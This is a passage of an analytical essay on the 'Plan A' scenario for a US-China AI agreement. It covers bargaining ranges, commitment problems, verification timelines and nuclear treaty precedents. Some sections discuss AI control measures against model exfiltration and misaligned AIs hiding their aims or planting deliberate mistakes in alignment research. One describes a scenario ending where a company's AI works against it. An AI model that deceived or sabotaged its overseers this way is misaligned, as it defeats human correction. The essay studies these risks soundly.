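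That row covers several changes. The tools have to become accurate about the long-term effects of policies, people have to trust them, and politicians have to follow their advice even when doing so hurts them. A tool could earn a good reputation by forecasting next month's inflation, because anyone can check the result. But Congress would have to vote on a citizens' dividend years before anyone could check a forecast of its effects. A senator could also reasonably doubt the most capable AIs' advice about how to regulate AI, because during the same years they work under safeguards in case they are dishonest.

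One of the exercises gives reason for caution about the last of these changes. AIs at several companies told everyone they could that they couldn't safely align the next generation, and recommended a pause. The chief executives told them to go faster because otherwise their rivals would win. This was only a game, and it had no deal with China, whereas Plan A would remove some of the pressure to race. But the players who ignored good advice had a believable motive, so a complete row would include an explanation of why real politicians with such motives would behave differently.

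### How the consortium settles disputes

In the scenario, the states that join the deal form the Consortium, which steers AI research, decides which systems companies may release, and at one point pauses progress. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* accepts that these decisions turn out well in the story, and asks whether it is a prediction or only a hope that powerful states would choose so wisely.

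The critic's main example is a dispute in 2031. A Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI system pick up new abilities while in use. This could be very valuable, but it would undermine safety checks done before release. Because all research is public, the whole world soon knows. Chinese regulators see no problem, while American ones want a ban. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too. In general, the scenario predicts that states will ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, with each state's view weighted by its bargaining power.

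The critic objects that this is only half of a deal. States normally sign agreements so that they don't have to settle every dispute by raw strength. The World Trade Organization's procedure for trade disputes, for example, is supposed to allow outcomes that the balance of power alone would not. Plan A describes in detail how either side could destroy the other's new data centres, but it contains no procedure for settling disputes before that point. The critic expects governments to hesitate to sign such an agreement, and suspects the procedure is missing because one that suited the United States would tend not to suit China, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

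Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had chosen well. He invited the critic to propose something better. He argued that even without a formal procedure, public research and the threat to destroy data centres would be a significant improvement on the present. He later told Rodriguez that he expects the bargaining to be messy at first and hopes it will develop into a more formal process run by experts.

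The critic answered that the lack of structure is itself a reason not to sign. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show both sides whether missiles are in the air. No instrument can detect the start of a dangerous AI project, so a government would have to rely on experts who often disagree. That government might also destroy its rival's data centres for some unrelated advantage.

Kokotajlo's reply is a good answer to anyone who prefers an unregulated race, since states should choose to bargain with full information rather than without it. But a comparison with the present can't explain why the bargaining would lead to wise decisions, and the scenario depends on those decisions. The actors, power, motives and mechanism in the row support the forecast that the states will decide something, but they don't explain why the decision would be wise.

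A better procedure would not fully fix the row either. Kokotajlo thinks that if Plan A fails after it begins, the most likely reason is that regulators mistakenly approve dangerous AIs. He worries most about the early years, when regulators have the least experience. If American and Chinese regulators make the same mistake, they have no dispute to settle. So the row needs separate explanations of how states would resolve disagreements and how they would notice a shared error.

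A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post on LessWrong, an online forum, tried to fill in the row with people who behave like ordinary officials. In the commenter's story, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new dataset. Academics feel that its model has become smarter, though the standard tests don't directly show it. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they care about fish harmed by a data centre in the ocean. While the regulator talks to its Indian counterpart, companies elsewhere copy the technique. Later there is a sign that models trained this way may be more inclined to scheme, but the president is busy with a war and an environmental conference. Nobody in the story wants to break the agreement. The commenter allows that AI assistants would probably help the regulators, and the story is no more evidence than the authors' own. But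 both stories start from the same public research and only one leads to a ban, so the authors would need to explain why theirs is more likely.

### Using AI systems to solve alignment

The authors have done the most to explain how AI systems would help solve alignment. Alexander gives two reasons why systems at the level of top human experts might do this research safely. They may not be capable enough to be fully hostile, and if they are hostile, developers can rely on control, which means preventing AI systems from doing harm even when they try to. Humans and other AIs would monitor the systems, and the guarded data centres would have connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades.

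Kokotajlo argues that the research would succeed because there would be so much of it. He told Rodriguez that a billion AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast as humans could plausibly solve the problem in a few years. They would do 100 billion researcher-years of work each calendar year. His condition is that these AIs are already aligned and don't deceive anyone, so the row needs an earlier one in which confined systems become honest. Alexander recognises this too, and says that an important part of the early research would be making the AIs trustworthy enough not to fake the rest.

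Control doesn't complete that earlier row. A guard can stop an AI from leaving the building, but may not be able to tell whether its research contains a deliberate mistake. Kokotajlo himself warned Rodriguez that a clever misaligned AI could hide its aims until it no longer needed to. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects humans who work with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers. (He still sees some value in attempting Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut AI development down.)

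In the LessWrong discussion, one of the authors listed two conditions for this part of the scenario. Control has to work for AIs up to the level of top human experts, and those AIs then have to solve alignment within a couple of years. If control fails sooner, the states should pause at a lower level of capability, and if the research takes longer, they should extend the pause. This is a good way to present an uncertain step, because readers can see what it depends on and what the authors would do if it failed. But both remedies require people to notice the failure. If the AIs produce a wrong solution that looks right, nobody will extend the pause. The scenario therefore doesn't explain how people would recognise a wrong solution to a problem they couldn't solve themselves.

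A related gap is how the scenario's AIs become competent at philosophy, which they need for questions such as what counts as torture. When a commenter asked about this, one author agreed that it might be very difficult and might not happen by default, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The author explained that in Plan A, many people have years of access to AIs of roughly human ability and will "(hopefully) make progress". That is a hope rather than evidence, so the evidence column for this step stays blank.

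### When a planner may assume a step

"AI 2027" is more open about luck. It has two endings, and in the hopeful one, the leading American company discovers that its most advanced AI is working against it. The company shuts the system down, goes back to an older model, and within months builds new ones that turn out to be aligned. "AI 2027" warns that this ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions and some luck, and that its authors don't endorse many of the choices in it. Mowshowitz compares this ending to a "hail mary pass", a desperate long throw by a losing American football team, and says the authors made things turn out well to show that success is possible in theory.

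That is a proper use of a stipulation. The ending illustrates how the goal could be possible, and the authors don't present it as likely or as good advice. Because they mentioned the luck, readers can ask how much of it people would need. Plan A later gave a rough answer for a similar path, in which the leading laboratory gives up part of its lead to work on safety. It refers readers to the hopeful ending of "AI 2027" for how that path might continue. Hamamoto reports that Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of misaligned AIs taking over on this path at roughly 70 per cent, while Greenblatt put it at about 20 per cent. So even people who wrote a scenario together can disagree widely about how much luck it needs.

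A planner may assume a step will happen if she says so and makes her conclusion conditional on it. For example, the two friends can ask their builder, "If the loan comes through in March, can you finish the kitchen by July?" His answer is useful whether or not they get the loan. But if he says yes, they would be wrong to tell the landlord that the bakery will open in September, because that still depends on the loan.

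Kokotajlo's team has tested Plan A in roughly ten exercises, which begin with the assumption that the United States and China have already informally agreed to something like it. The players then work out the details. Kokotajlo stated this assumption when he described the exercises, and repeated it when he told Rodriguez that they have gone much better on average than the other games. The result is some evidence that a world that starts with such a deal does better, but no evidence that the two governments would make one, because the organisers assumed the deal before the game began. If someone later wrote that war games favour Plan A and left out the assumed deal, the assumption would look like a finding.

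A planner also has to grant rival plans the same assumption. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter asked why governments with enough political will for Plan A wouldn't dismantle the factories that make AI chips instead. One author replied that they might well have the will for that too, and that it could plausibly be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that secret projects might gain a larger advantage in a world with little other compute. That is the right kind of reason to prefer Plan A, because it still applies when both plans start with an equally wise government. If Plan A looked better only because its own government was assumed never to make a mistake, the difference would come from that assumption rather than from the plans.

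## Checking whether rivals would agree

One step in Plan A is that China accepts the deal, and a planner might explain this by writing "both governments fear losing control of AI". That is a motive, but two parties can fear the same outcome and still not agree on how to avoid it. Suppose the two bakers and their landlord all lose money each month the shop stands empty. If he would accept 1,800 a month and they could pay 2,200, both sides would accept any rent in between. But if he believes a phone shop would pay him 2,500, there is no rent both sides would accept, and the shop may stay empty.

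The bargaining range is the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Friedman argues that Plan A confuses a shared interest with a bargain. He says both governments could reasonably fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the technological lead, who sets the limits on capability, who inspects sites linked to the military, and how to divide the gains.

### The bargaining range in numbers

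Suppose that a leader and a follower are racing for a prize worth 100. Racing carries a 20 per cent chance of ruin for both, in which case neither gets anything. A deal to slow down would cut that chance to 5 per cent and let them divide the prize as they like. (All of these numbers are invented.)

If both sides think the leader would win 70 per cent of the races that don't end in ruin, the leader expects 0.8 × 70 = 56 from racing and the follower expects 0.8 × 30 = 24. The deal is worth 95 in total, 15 more than their combined 80 from racing. The leader will accept anything above 56 and the follower anything above 24, so both will accept any deal that gives the leader between 56 and 71.

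Now suppose the leader thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning and the follower thinks it has a 40 per cent chance. The leader expects 72 and the follower expects 32, which add up to 104, so no division of 95 can satisfy both, even though they fear ruin as much as before. Their estimated chances of winning add up to 130 per cent, so at least one of them is too optimistic, but possibly neither of them knows that.

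| What the two sides believe | Leader expects from racing | Follower expects from racing | Total | Does a range exist? | Would both accept an equal split (47.5 each)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader would win 70% of the time | 56 | 24 | 80 | Yes | No, the leader would refuse |
| Each has an even chance | 40 | 40 | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| The leader says 90%, the follower gives itself 40% | 72 | 32 | 104 | No | No, the leader would refuse |
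| The same, but both put the chance of ruin from racing at 30% | 63 | 28 | 91 | Yes, barely | No, the leader would refuse |

A greater fear of ruin can therefore restore a range of deals acceptable to both sides that overconfidence had removed. But a particular deal may still fall outside that range. When both sides agree that the leader would win 70 per cent of the time, many deals would work, but an equal split would not.

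The two sides can't always settle their disagreement by sharing information. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement could spare both of them the losses of war. Part of his answer is that states know things about their own strength that their rivals don't, and have reasons to bluff. A laboratory could prove it was ahead by showing a rival its best unreleased model, but this would give away some of its lead. Plan A would make research public, but only after both governments had signed.

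### The commitment problem

A deal that suits both sides today can fail because one of them will want different terms later. Suppose the landlord offers the bakers a low rent. Once they had installed ovens that they can't move, he could double the rent, and if they foresee this they won't install the ovens. A ten-year lease solves the problem because a court will enforce it, but governments have no such court above them. Fearon used the term "commitment problem" for this situation, in which states may fail to reach a settlement that both would prefer because one of them would have a reason to break it later.

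In the invented race, suppose the two sides agree to give the leader 65 and the follower 30. The deal also opens up research, and after three years they are equally strong, so racing would now be worth 40 to each. The follower will no longer settle for 30. It will demand at least 40, which leaves the leader with at most 55. A leader that foresees this will compare 55 with the 56 it expects from racing now, and will race. Both would have done better under the original terms, but the follower couldn't credibly promise to keep to them. (The example ignores whatever the leader would gain during the three years, which could tip the balance back.)

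Plan A would deliberately shift the balance. One of its principles, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, is that other companies and countries should be able to catch up with the leaders. The plan lets each side destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapses, but China would still know everything that American laboratories had published. Friedman points out that monitoring can show whether a government is meeting its obligations, but not why it should keep accepting them as technology, leaders and relative power change. He reports that the authors see a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

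Kokotajlo's partial answer is that leaving the deal would do a country more harm each year, as its economy comes to depend on the new data centres it would lose. In the example, if breaking the deal reduced the follower's payoff by 12, it would get only 28 by racing and would do better to keep its 30. This works as long as the loss would hurt both sides, but a country whose economy relied less on AI chips might be hurt less.

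He also expects the deal to work more like the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War than like a treaty that governments sign and then carry out separately. Hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact and could adjust the terms as circumstances changed. But in the example, the leader is afraid of an adjustment in the follower's favour. The wartime alliance also broke down within a few years of Germany's defeat.

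### Why China might sign

In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander argues that China would accept the plan because it has much the same worries as America about the speed of change, social disruption and human extinction, and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be in its favour. In the scenario, America has a significant lead in 2029 and enough extra compute to keep extending it.

Kokotajlo doesn't think Chinese leaders see things this way yet. He told 80,000 Hours that they probably don't take loss of control very seriously, and probably believe that their position will improve with time. He expects them to refuse a deal as long as they believe both. He thinks they could change their minds if they see more incidents in which AI systems escape control, or if they realise that superintelligence is a few years away and that they won't catch up by then.

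The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether Chinese leaders will come to expect defeat. Its author puts America's lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and isn't sure whether it will grow or shrink. China leads in batteries, solar panels, electricity and industrial robots, among other things. Even if America kept its eight-month lead, that might not be enough to dominate China, or Chinese leaders might not notice in time that it was. China, a rising and confident country, would have to decide within a few years that it needs one of the most invasive agreements in history.

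Kokotajlo's team replied to the critic that if China catches up, it will have less reason to want a deal but America will have more. The invented race supports this reply, because when both sides think their chances are even, an equal split suits both. But the reply assumes the two governments change their minds together. If China becomes more confident and America doesn't become less so, the range of deals both would accept shrinks and may disappear.

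Their public statements already suggest this. In the summer of 2026, according to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was probably many years behind in making its own chips. Both sides have reasons to sound confident before a negotiation, so these statements are weak evidence of what either government privately believes.

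Chinese leaders might also understand the danger and still refuse. Friedman criticises the authors for treating China's disagreement as a lack of information. He thinks the Communist Party could reasonably prefer weaker AI under its own control to stronger AI in a consortium that exposes its research and limits its military. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* adds that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. It says these strategists also believe that concessions to America hastened the Soviet Union's decline.

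That suspicion applies more to a deal that would freeze America's lead than to Plan A, which would let China catch up. But being inspected would still make a deal less attractive. In the invented race, a deal is worth 15 more than racing to the two sides combined when they agree about who is ahead. If admitting the other's inspectors made the deal worth 8 less to each side, the total loss of 16 would outweigh that gain.

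Smuggled chips could prevent a deal even if both governments wanted one. Kokotajlo points out that the Chinese government may not know where all the chips smuggled into the country are. It could then truthfully declare every chip it knew of and still appear to be hiding a secret project. He therefore favors either properly enforcing America's chip export controls or repealing them.

### Why America might refuse

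When Rodriguez asked which side was less likely to want a deal, Kokotajlo guessed the United States. He expects Americans to take loss of control more seriously than the Chinese do, but also to think they should keep going because they are ahead.

Friedman thinks the terms make this worse. Plan A would give China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. He argues that these concessions are the ones most likely to make Washington refuse, but that Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by an employee of the AI evaluation organisation METR, supports the plan's openness but accepts that it would require America to willingly give up much of its lead over China.

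In the invented race, the follower would gladly accept a tie, which raises its expected payoff from 24 to 47.5. The leader would refuse because it expects 56 from racing. A bargain is still possible if the follower also gives the leader something worth between 8.5 and 23.5. Friedman is therefore right that a bare tie would fail under these beliefs, but that doesn't mean every deal would. Kokotajlo says that his team has no strong opinion about what concessions the governments should trade, and invites anyone who finds the plan too conciliatory to propose a tougher version. The plan therefore doesn't specify the concessions needed to win over Washington.

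Whether America needs such a payment depends on how dangerous its president thinks racing is. Kokotajlo thinks that AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions, and puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even with Plan A. A president might put the chance of ruin from racing at 50 per cent and still expect to win 70 per cent of the races that avoid it. If outright victory is worth 100 and defeat or ruin is worth nothing, racing would be worth 35 to him and an equal split under Plan A 42.5, so he should sign without asking for anything more. A president who put the chance of ruin at 20 per cent with racing and 5 per cent with Plan A should refuse the same offer, because racing would be worth 56 and the split 47.5. The appeal of Plan A's bargain therefore depends on whether the government shares its authors' fears.

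Kokotajlo also offers reasons for Americans who don't share them. If America won, he argues, power might go to one company's chief executive or to a president who became a dictator, so ordinary citizens, soldiers and most AI company employees would have good reason to prefer a deal. Other countries might also start a war to avoid being left powerless. He admits that the president and the chief executives would be the hardest to persuade, because they might be tempted to race and take control themselves. Plan A depends on the president making the offer, but a president who feared losing a power struggle to a chief executive might see the appeal.

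One commentator whom Mowshowitz cites thinks that China might accept equality with America but not a deal that formalized American superiority. Another adds that America will insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz infers that if the first commentator is right, there is probably no deal both sides would accept, because even a wise American government couldn't grant equality without getting a lot in return. But he thinks that desperate times could change this and that there is much to gain from a deal. He also notes that peace treaties often involve concessions that looked impossible until the day of signing.

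He is right that a deal can look impossible and still happen. But many other deals looked impossible and were never signed, and a list of successful treaties leaves these out. *Plan A by AI 2040* compares the prospects for a deal with those in the late 1940s, when limits on nuclear weapons looked at least as hard to agree on. It says the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, "wasn't hopelessly far from working". The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and an arms race followed. The comparison is a good reason to give a deal some chance, but not a high one.

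### Assuming too much rivalry

Richard Ngo, by contrast, thinks Plan A exaggerates the rivalry between America and China and pays too little attention to politics inside each country. He expects AI to cause serious political disruption in both well before superintelligence, and thinks this disruption would make their leaders cautious. In America, Republicans fear a repeat of what they see as censorship by social media companies, and Democrats worry about the power of technology billionaires. Chinese leaders care above all about stability, and their people could use AI to express discontent.

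Ngo cites the Cold War, when the United States could have competed much harder against the Soviet Union than it did. Domestic conflicts over issues such as civil rights and Vietnam took up much of the country's attention, and he thinks the hardest racing was confined to space. He fears that plans built around distrust could help create it, because they make racing look normal and restraint look naive.

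Kokotajlo, who regrets leaving domestic rules until after the deal, told 80,000 Hours that he partly agrees, because many Americans already want heavy regulation of AI whatever other countries do. A deal could follow domestic regulation if China raced ahead. He would explore requiring companies to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research and training. He guesses that this would slow progress by a quarter to a half, and that China would slow too, because much of its progress comes from copying American work.

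Mowshowitz dislikes the race framing but would keep it, because people in Washington talk that way and would dismiss a scenario that ignored the distrust. He also cites a critic who thinks the authors don't take American hostility to China seriously enough. The authors can't satisfy both critics, and they may be overestimating or underestimating the hostility. A planner who underestimates it will assume a deal that nobody signs, while one who overestimates it may spend years on a treaty when ordinary laws would have achieved much of the same result sooner.

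Ngo's objection also changes what each side can expect without a deal, and the bargaining range depends on that. Suppose both countries slow down for their own reasons, and the chance of ruin without a deal falls from 20 per cent to 8. If they agree about who is ahead, they now expect 92 between them without a deal and 95 with one. They are much safer than before but have less reason to sign, since a gain of 3 might not make up for what they would lose by admitting inspectors.

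### US-China talks by December 2026

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but nothing they have announced comes close to Plan A. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first on AI under the Trump administration. They took place that September during trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called them candid, in-depth and constructive. CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says it has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019.

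When Xi visited Washington later in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The visit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which covers a speech Bessent gave on 10 November. In that speech, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are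 Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi calling for AI to remain under human control. The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)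 reported a broader agreement on AI safety, but the specific commitment Bessent described was about military decisions. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

These agreements were relatively easy to reach because they hardly affect who would win a race. Two governments can set up a warning channel even if each is certain that it is ahead. Friedman would start with steps like these, including crisis hotlines and human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and would treat Plan A as a distant possible endpoint. A working channel may give officials some practice in believing each other's reports, but it is little evidence that either government would publish its research or admit inspectors.

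The most important question for Plan A is whether to accept an enforced tie. Washington was against one in late 2026, since it would end the lead that Trump and Bessent want to keep. That position could change by 2029, when a new president makes the offer in the scenario. Kokotajlo's favourite example of a quick reversal is the Trump administration, which opposed all sorts of AI regulation and then, by his account, ordered that Anthropic's model Claude no longer be deployed because users might get around its safeguards.

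### Questions about rivals

These questions apply to any pathway that needs rivals to cooperate. They also apply to a plan to win the race, because such a plan needs the loser to accept defeat without starting a war.

1. What does each government expect to happen without a deal? The answer should come from its own statements and actions, because it will decide on the basis of its own beliefs and not the planner's.
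2. Do both sides think they are winning? If so, would a deal still be worth more than the total they expect from racing?
3. Is the proposed deal in the bargaining range, or only some other deal? If one side would lose by it, what would the other side give in return?
4. How much would each side pay in lost secrecy and control just for taking part?
5. Who inside each country would gain or lose, and could the losers block the deal?
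6. Which side would grow stronger while the deal was in force, and why would it still accept the original terms?
7. If a government has to change its mind first, what would persuade it, and would that happen early enough?
8. How much would each country slow down for its own reasons, without any deal?
9. Have the governments already agreed to anything that cost them some of their relative power?

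## Checking the time institutions need

Even if the United States and China both want a deal, they have to carry it out in time. A planner who starts from the end date tends to divide the available years among the steps without asking how long each step takes.

On 1 March, the two bakers have 26 weeks until they want to open, and every step fits on their calendar. Suppose they then ask around and learn (the numbers here are invented) that banks take 3 to 10 weeks to approve such a loan, landlords 2 to 6 weeks to sign a lease, builders 10 to 20 weeks to install ovens, and inspectors 2 to 6 weeks to approve a kitchen. Each step has to wait for the one before it. If every step goes quickly, the bakers need 17 weeks. If each takes the middle of its range, they need 29.5 weeks and open in late September. If every step goes slowly, they need 42 weeks and open just before Christmas. So they can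 open by 1 September only if the steps go somewhat faster than usual.

### Listing tasks and authorities

A reader can check a longer pathway in the same way:

1. List the legal, administrative and technical tasks.
2. Mark which tasks can't start until others finish.
3. Name the body that has authority over each task, and anyone who could block it.
4. Give each task a range of durations, preferably from similar tasks in the past.
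5. Add up the ranges along the longest chain of tasks that have to wait for one another, and compare the total with the time available.

It helps to write down the ranges before looking at the plan's deadline, because people underestimate how long tasks take even without a deadline.

The third step often reveals tasks that the planner left out. For example, "America makes companies declare their chips" covers several decisions by different actors. As Friedman points out, private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts rule on property and constitutional claims, and states influence energy and construction. The Senate also has to consent to a formal treaty. AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, published the day after the scenario, describes American governance as a part of the plan that the team is especially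 uncertain about and that is further outside its expertise.

Running tasks in parallel saves time, but it can also make a timetable look safer than it is. Suppose a plan needs a new law, a monitoring device and a team of inspectors, and each has a 70 per cent chance of being ready within three years. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them will be ready by then is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or about 34 per cent. Raising that to 70 per cent would require each one to have a chance of about 89 per cent.

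The tasks probably aren't independent, since a determined president could speed up all three and a hostile Congress could delay them. If they always succeeded or failed together, the chance of completing all three would be 70 per cent. A planner who wants to use a figure well above 34 per cent should say what the tasks have in common.

### Plan A's three years

Friedman objects that Plan A goes from immature prototypes to mutual inspections, near-total accounting of compute and worldwide enforcement in about three years. For tasks that need a government's authority, the time is closer to one year. The new president takes office in January 2029, and according to Hamamoto, each side is confident by the end of that year that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of AI compute. Engineers can use the years before 2029, but a president can't order anyone to declare chips before taking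 office.

The table applies the procedure to the main tasks. The ranges are rough guesses to show the method, and a reader with better information should replace them.

| Task | Has to wait for | Who can do it or block it | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop devices that detect forbidden training | Funding and access to data centres | Engineering firms; both governments' security agencies | 1–4 years, starting in 2026 |
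| Give officials the power to demand declarations and admit foreign inspectors | The decision to seek a deal | President, Congress and courts; China's leaders | 1–12 months |
| Agree on what inspectors may see | Both governments' willingness to negotiate | President, and the Senate for a treaty; China's leaders | 3–24 months |
| Recruit and train inspectors | Money and a responsible agency | Congress; China's leaders | 6–12 months |
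| Check declarations and trace missing chips | Powers, rules and inspectors | Inspectors, chip owners and other governments | 6–18 months |
| Install the devices | Finished devices, powers and rules | Data-centre owners, device makers and both governments | 6–24 months |

Officials can't start checking the declarations until they have powers, rules and inspectors. On these guesses, getting them in place takes 6 to 24 months. The checking takes another 6 to 18, so the whole chain takes 12 to 42 months. The scenario allows at most 12, so the slowest preparation and the checking both have to take the shortest time listed in the table.

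The plan does shorten the chain in a sensible way. Hamamoto describes its first year as deliberately crude but easy to verify. Suppliers publish their large sales and buyers publish their purchases, so analysts from many countries can compare the lists. If a factory says it sold 50,000 chips to a company that declares only 40,000, an analyst can notice the missing 10,000 without visiting anyone or waiting for a new device. This could let some of the checking start before the inspectors are ready.

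But many of the records are in other countries. Friedman notes that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests in the chip industry and would bargain over exemptions, security guarantees and access to technology. In the scenario, most of the world joins the deal by the end of 2029. That adds a row for each important supplier country, each with its own legislature or courts.

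### Is the verification technology ready?

Alexander estimated in July 2026 that the monitoring technology was one to two years away. If he was right, it will be ready between mid-2027 and mid-2028, well before a president needs it. He discloses in *Introducing Plan A* that he recently recommended grants to organisations working on it, so he probably knows the field well but also has some stake in its success.

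Friedman gives a less encouraging picture. He reports that the project's own verification assessment concedes that many essential systems don't exist yet. According to him, it also rates core work on physical inspection, accurate reporting, large-scale monitoring and the prevention of leaks through side channels as "not started or not on track". (A side channel is an unintended signal, such as a machine's power use, that can reveal secrets.)

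This would be a strong admission, but Friedman paraphrases the assessment instead of quoting it. His source is probably the team's supplement on verification, and anyone relying on the claim should compare his wording with it. In its suggestions for further work, the AI Futures Project says only that aspects of one task, adapting existing data centres to run models but not train them, are in progress and need more work. That is milder than what Friedman reports, but it covers too little of his list to confirm or contradict his account.

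*AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026), by the hardware firm Amodo, also describes early work on the technology. Amodo says it is creating a pilot system on one rack of Nvidia chips. The system would record the data going in and out, and repeat some of the computations to check that the operator ran what it said it ran. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing such mechanisms against a government-funded red team, a group whose job is to defeat them. The red team controls the test plan and publishes the failures as well as the successes.

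*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a system that engineers could in principle build from off-the-shelf parts and fit to existing chips. In its plan, critics would still improve the design on paper before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory. The system also needs guards and inspections to make sure the devices are wired correctly. *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the field as tiny and short of talent and funding. Yet Hamamoto's figures imply that the inspectors in the scenario have to account for computing power equal to about 280 million Nvidia H100 chips.

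Alexander and Friedman could both be right if they mean different things by "ready". Engineers might have a working device by 2028, but factories would still have to mass-produce it, Chinese security experts would have to take samples apart to look for hidden access, and technicians would have to install it. A good timetable lists each of these tasks separately. 80,000 Hours reports that the hardware might add only 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre, so money probably isn't the main obstacle. Even after buying the devices, a government could fail to persuade its rival that they work.

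*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) suggests a way to make the timetable less tight. It concludes that checking AI agreements could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if governments prepare. They would need affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets. They would also need an incomplete verification system already in operation, with legal powers and precedents that let them close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. For Plan A, this would move work from 2029 to earlier years. The team gives similar advice. Hamamoto says its September 2026 summary for policymakers recommends tracking compute, hiring more AI experts into government and funding verification research now.

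### Two nuclear treaties

Past agreements can help a planner set the ranges, but only if the planner treats negotiation, entry into force and inspection separately. Two treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union show why. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of missiles.

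| Stage | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Spring 1974 to July 1974 | November 1981 to December 1987, with a break of over a year |
| Entry into force | December 1990 | June 1988 |
| On-site checks | Joint trial measurements in August and September 1988 | Inspections from July 1988 |

Negotiating the INF Treaty took six years, but inspectors were visiting missile sites less than seven months after the signing. The United States created an inspection agency in January 1988 and had teams ready by July. So a government can train inspectors quickly, at least when it can draw on military staff and the inspectors' main job is to count missiles at declared sites.

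The two governments negotiated the test ban quickly but took much longer to ratify it. Both said they would respect the limit in the meantime, but the Reagan administration wanted better ways to measure Soviet explosions before it would ratify the treaty. In 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure one of its tests, and in 1990 the two governments agreed on new verification rules. Amodo cites this joint experiment as a model for AI.

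The two treaties suggest that counting objects is easier to organise than agreeing on a disputed measurement, though two cases are too few to show how long an AI agreement would usually take. Plan A's first year consists largely of counting chips, which is more like the INF inspections, but its later stages depend on measuring what the chips are doing, as the test ban depended on a disputed measurement. Kokotajlo expects officials to be in constant contact, which might avoid a long wait for ratification, but they would still have to agree on what the measurements mean.

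### State capacity depends on the task

Friedman thinks state capacity, a government's ability to get things done, is specific to particular tasks. He therefore disagrees that powerful governments can do almost anything once they are frightened enough. China is good at financing infrastructure, directing companies and allocating land and power, but much less suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure of work linked to its military. The United States has stronger legal institutions and more private expertise, but is less able to direct companies quickly. He says Plan A is in effect written as if each country had the strengths of both.

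This is a useful check on the authority column. The planner should ask whether the body named in the row has done something similar before, because a strong government isn't enough. The Plan A team tries to make up for officials' lack of expertise by publishing research for outside evaluators to study. Friedman accepts that this would reduce the knowledge an agency needs, but says it wouldn't give the agency legal authority, skill at buying equipment or a way to settle appeals.

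He may underestimate how much these abilities can change. China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has since admitted international inspectors to declared sites. A chemical plant is less sensitive than a leading AI laboratory, so this is weak evidence that China would run Plan A's inspections well. But it shows that a secretive government can learn to host inspectors, given agreed rules and some practice.

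### What governments did quickly in 2020

The Covid-19 pandemic showed that institutions sometimes act much faster than usual. On 27 March 2020, sixteen days after the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic, the United States enacted a relief law worth about 2.2 trillion dollars. By then, many state governors had ordered businesses to close and people to stay at home. A forecast based on how long Congress normally takes to pass a large spending bill would have been badly wrong.

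The same crisis didn't speed up everything equally. The federal tax agency sent the first relief payments by mid-April, mostly to people whose bank details it already had. State unemployment offices had to process millions of new claims, often with old computer systems, and many people waited weeks or months. Both paid out money under the same law, which supports Friedman's view that capacity depends on the task.

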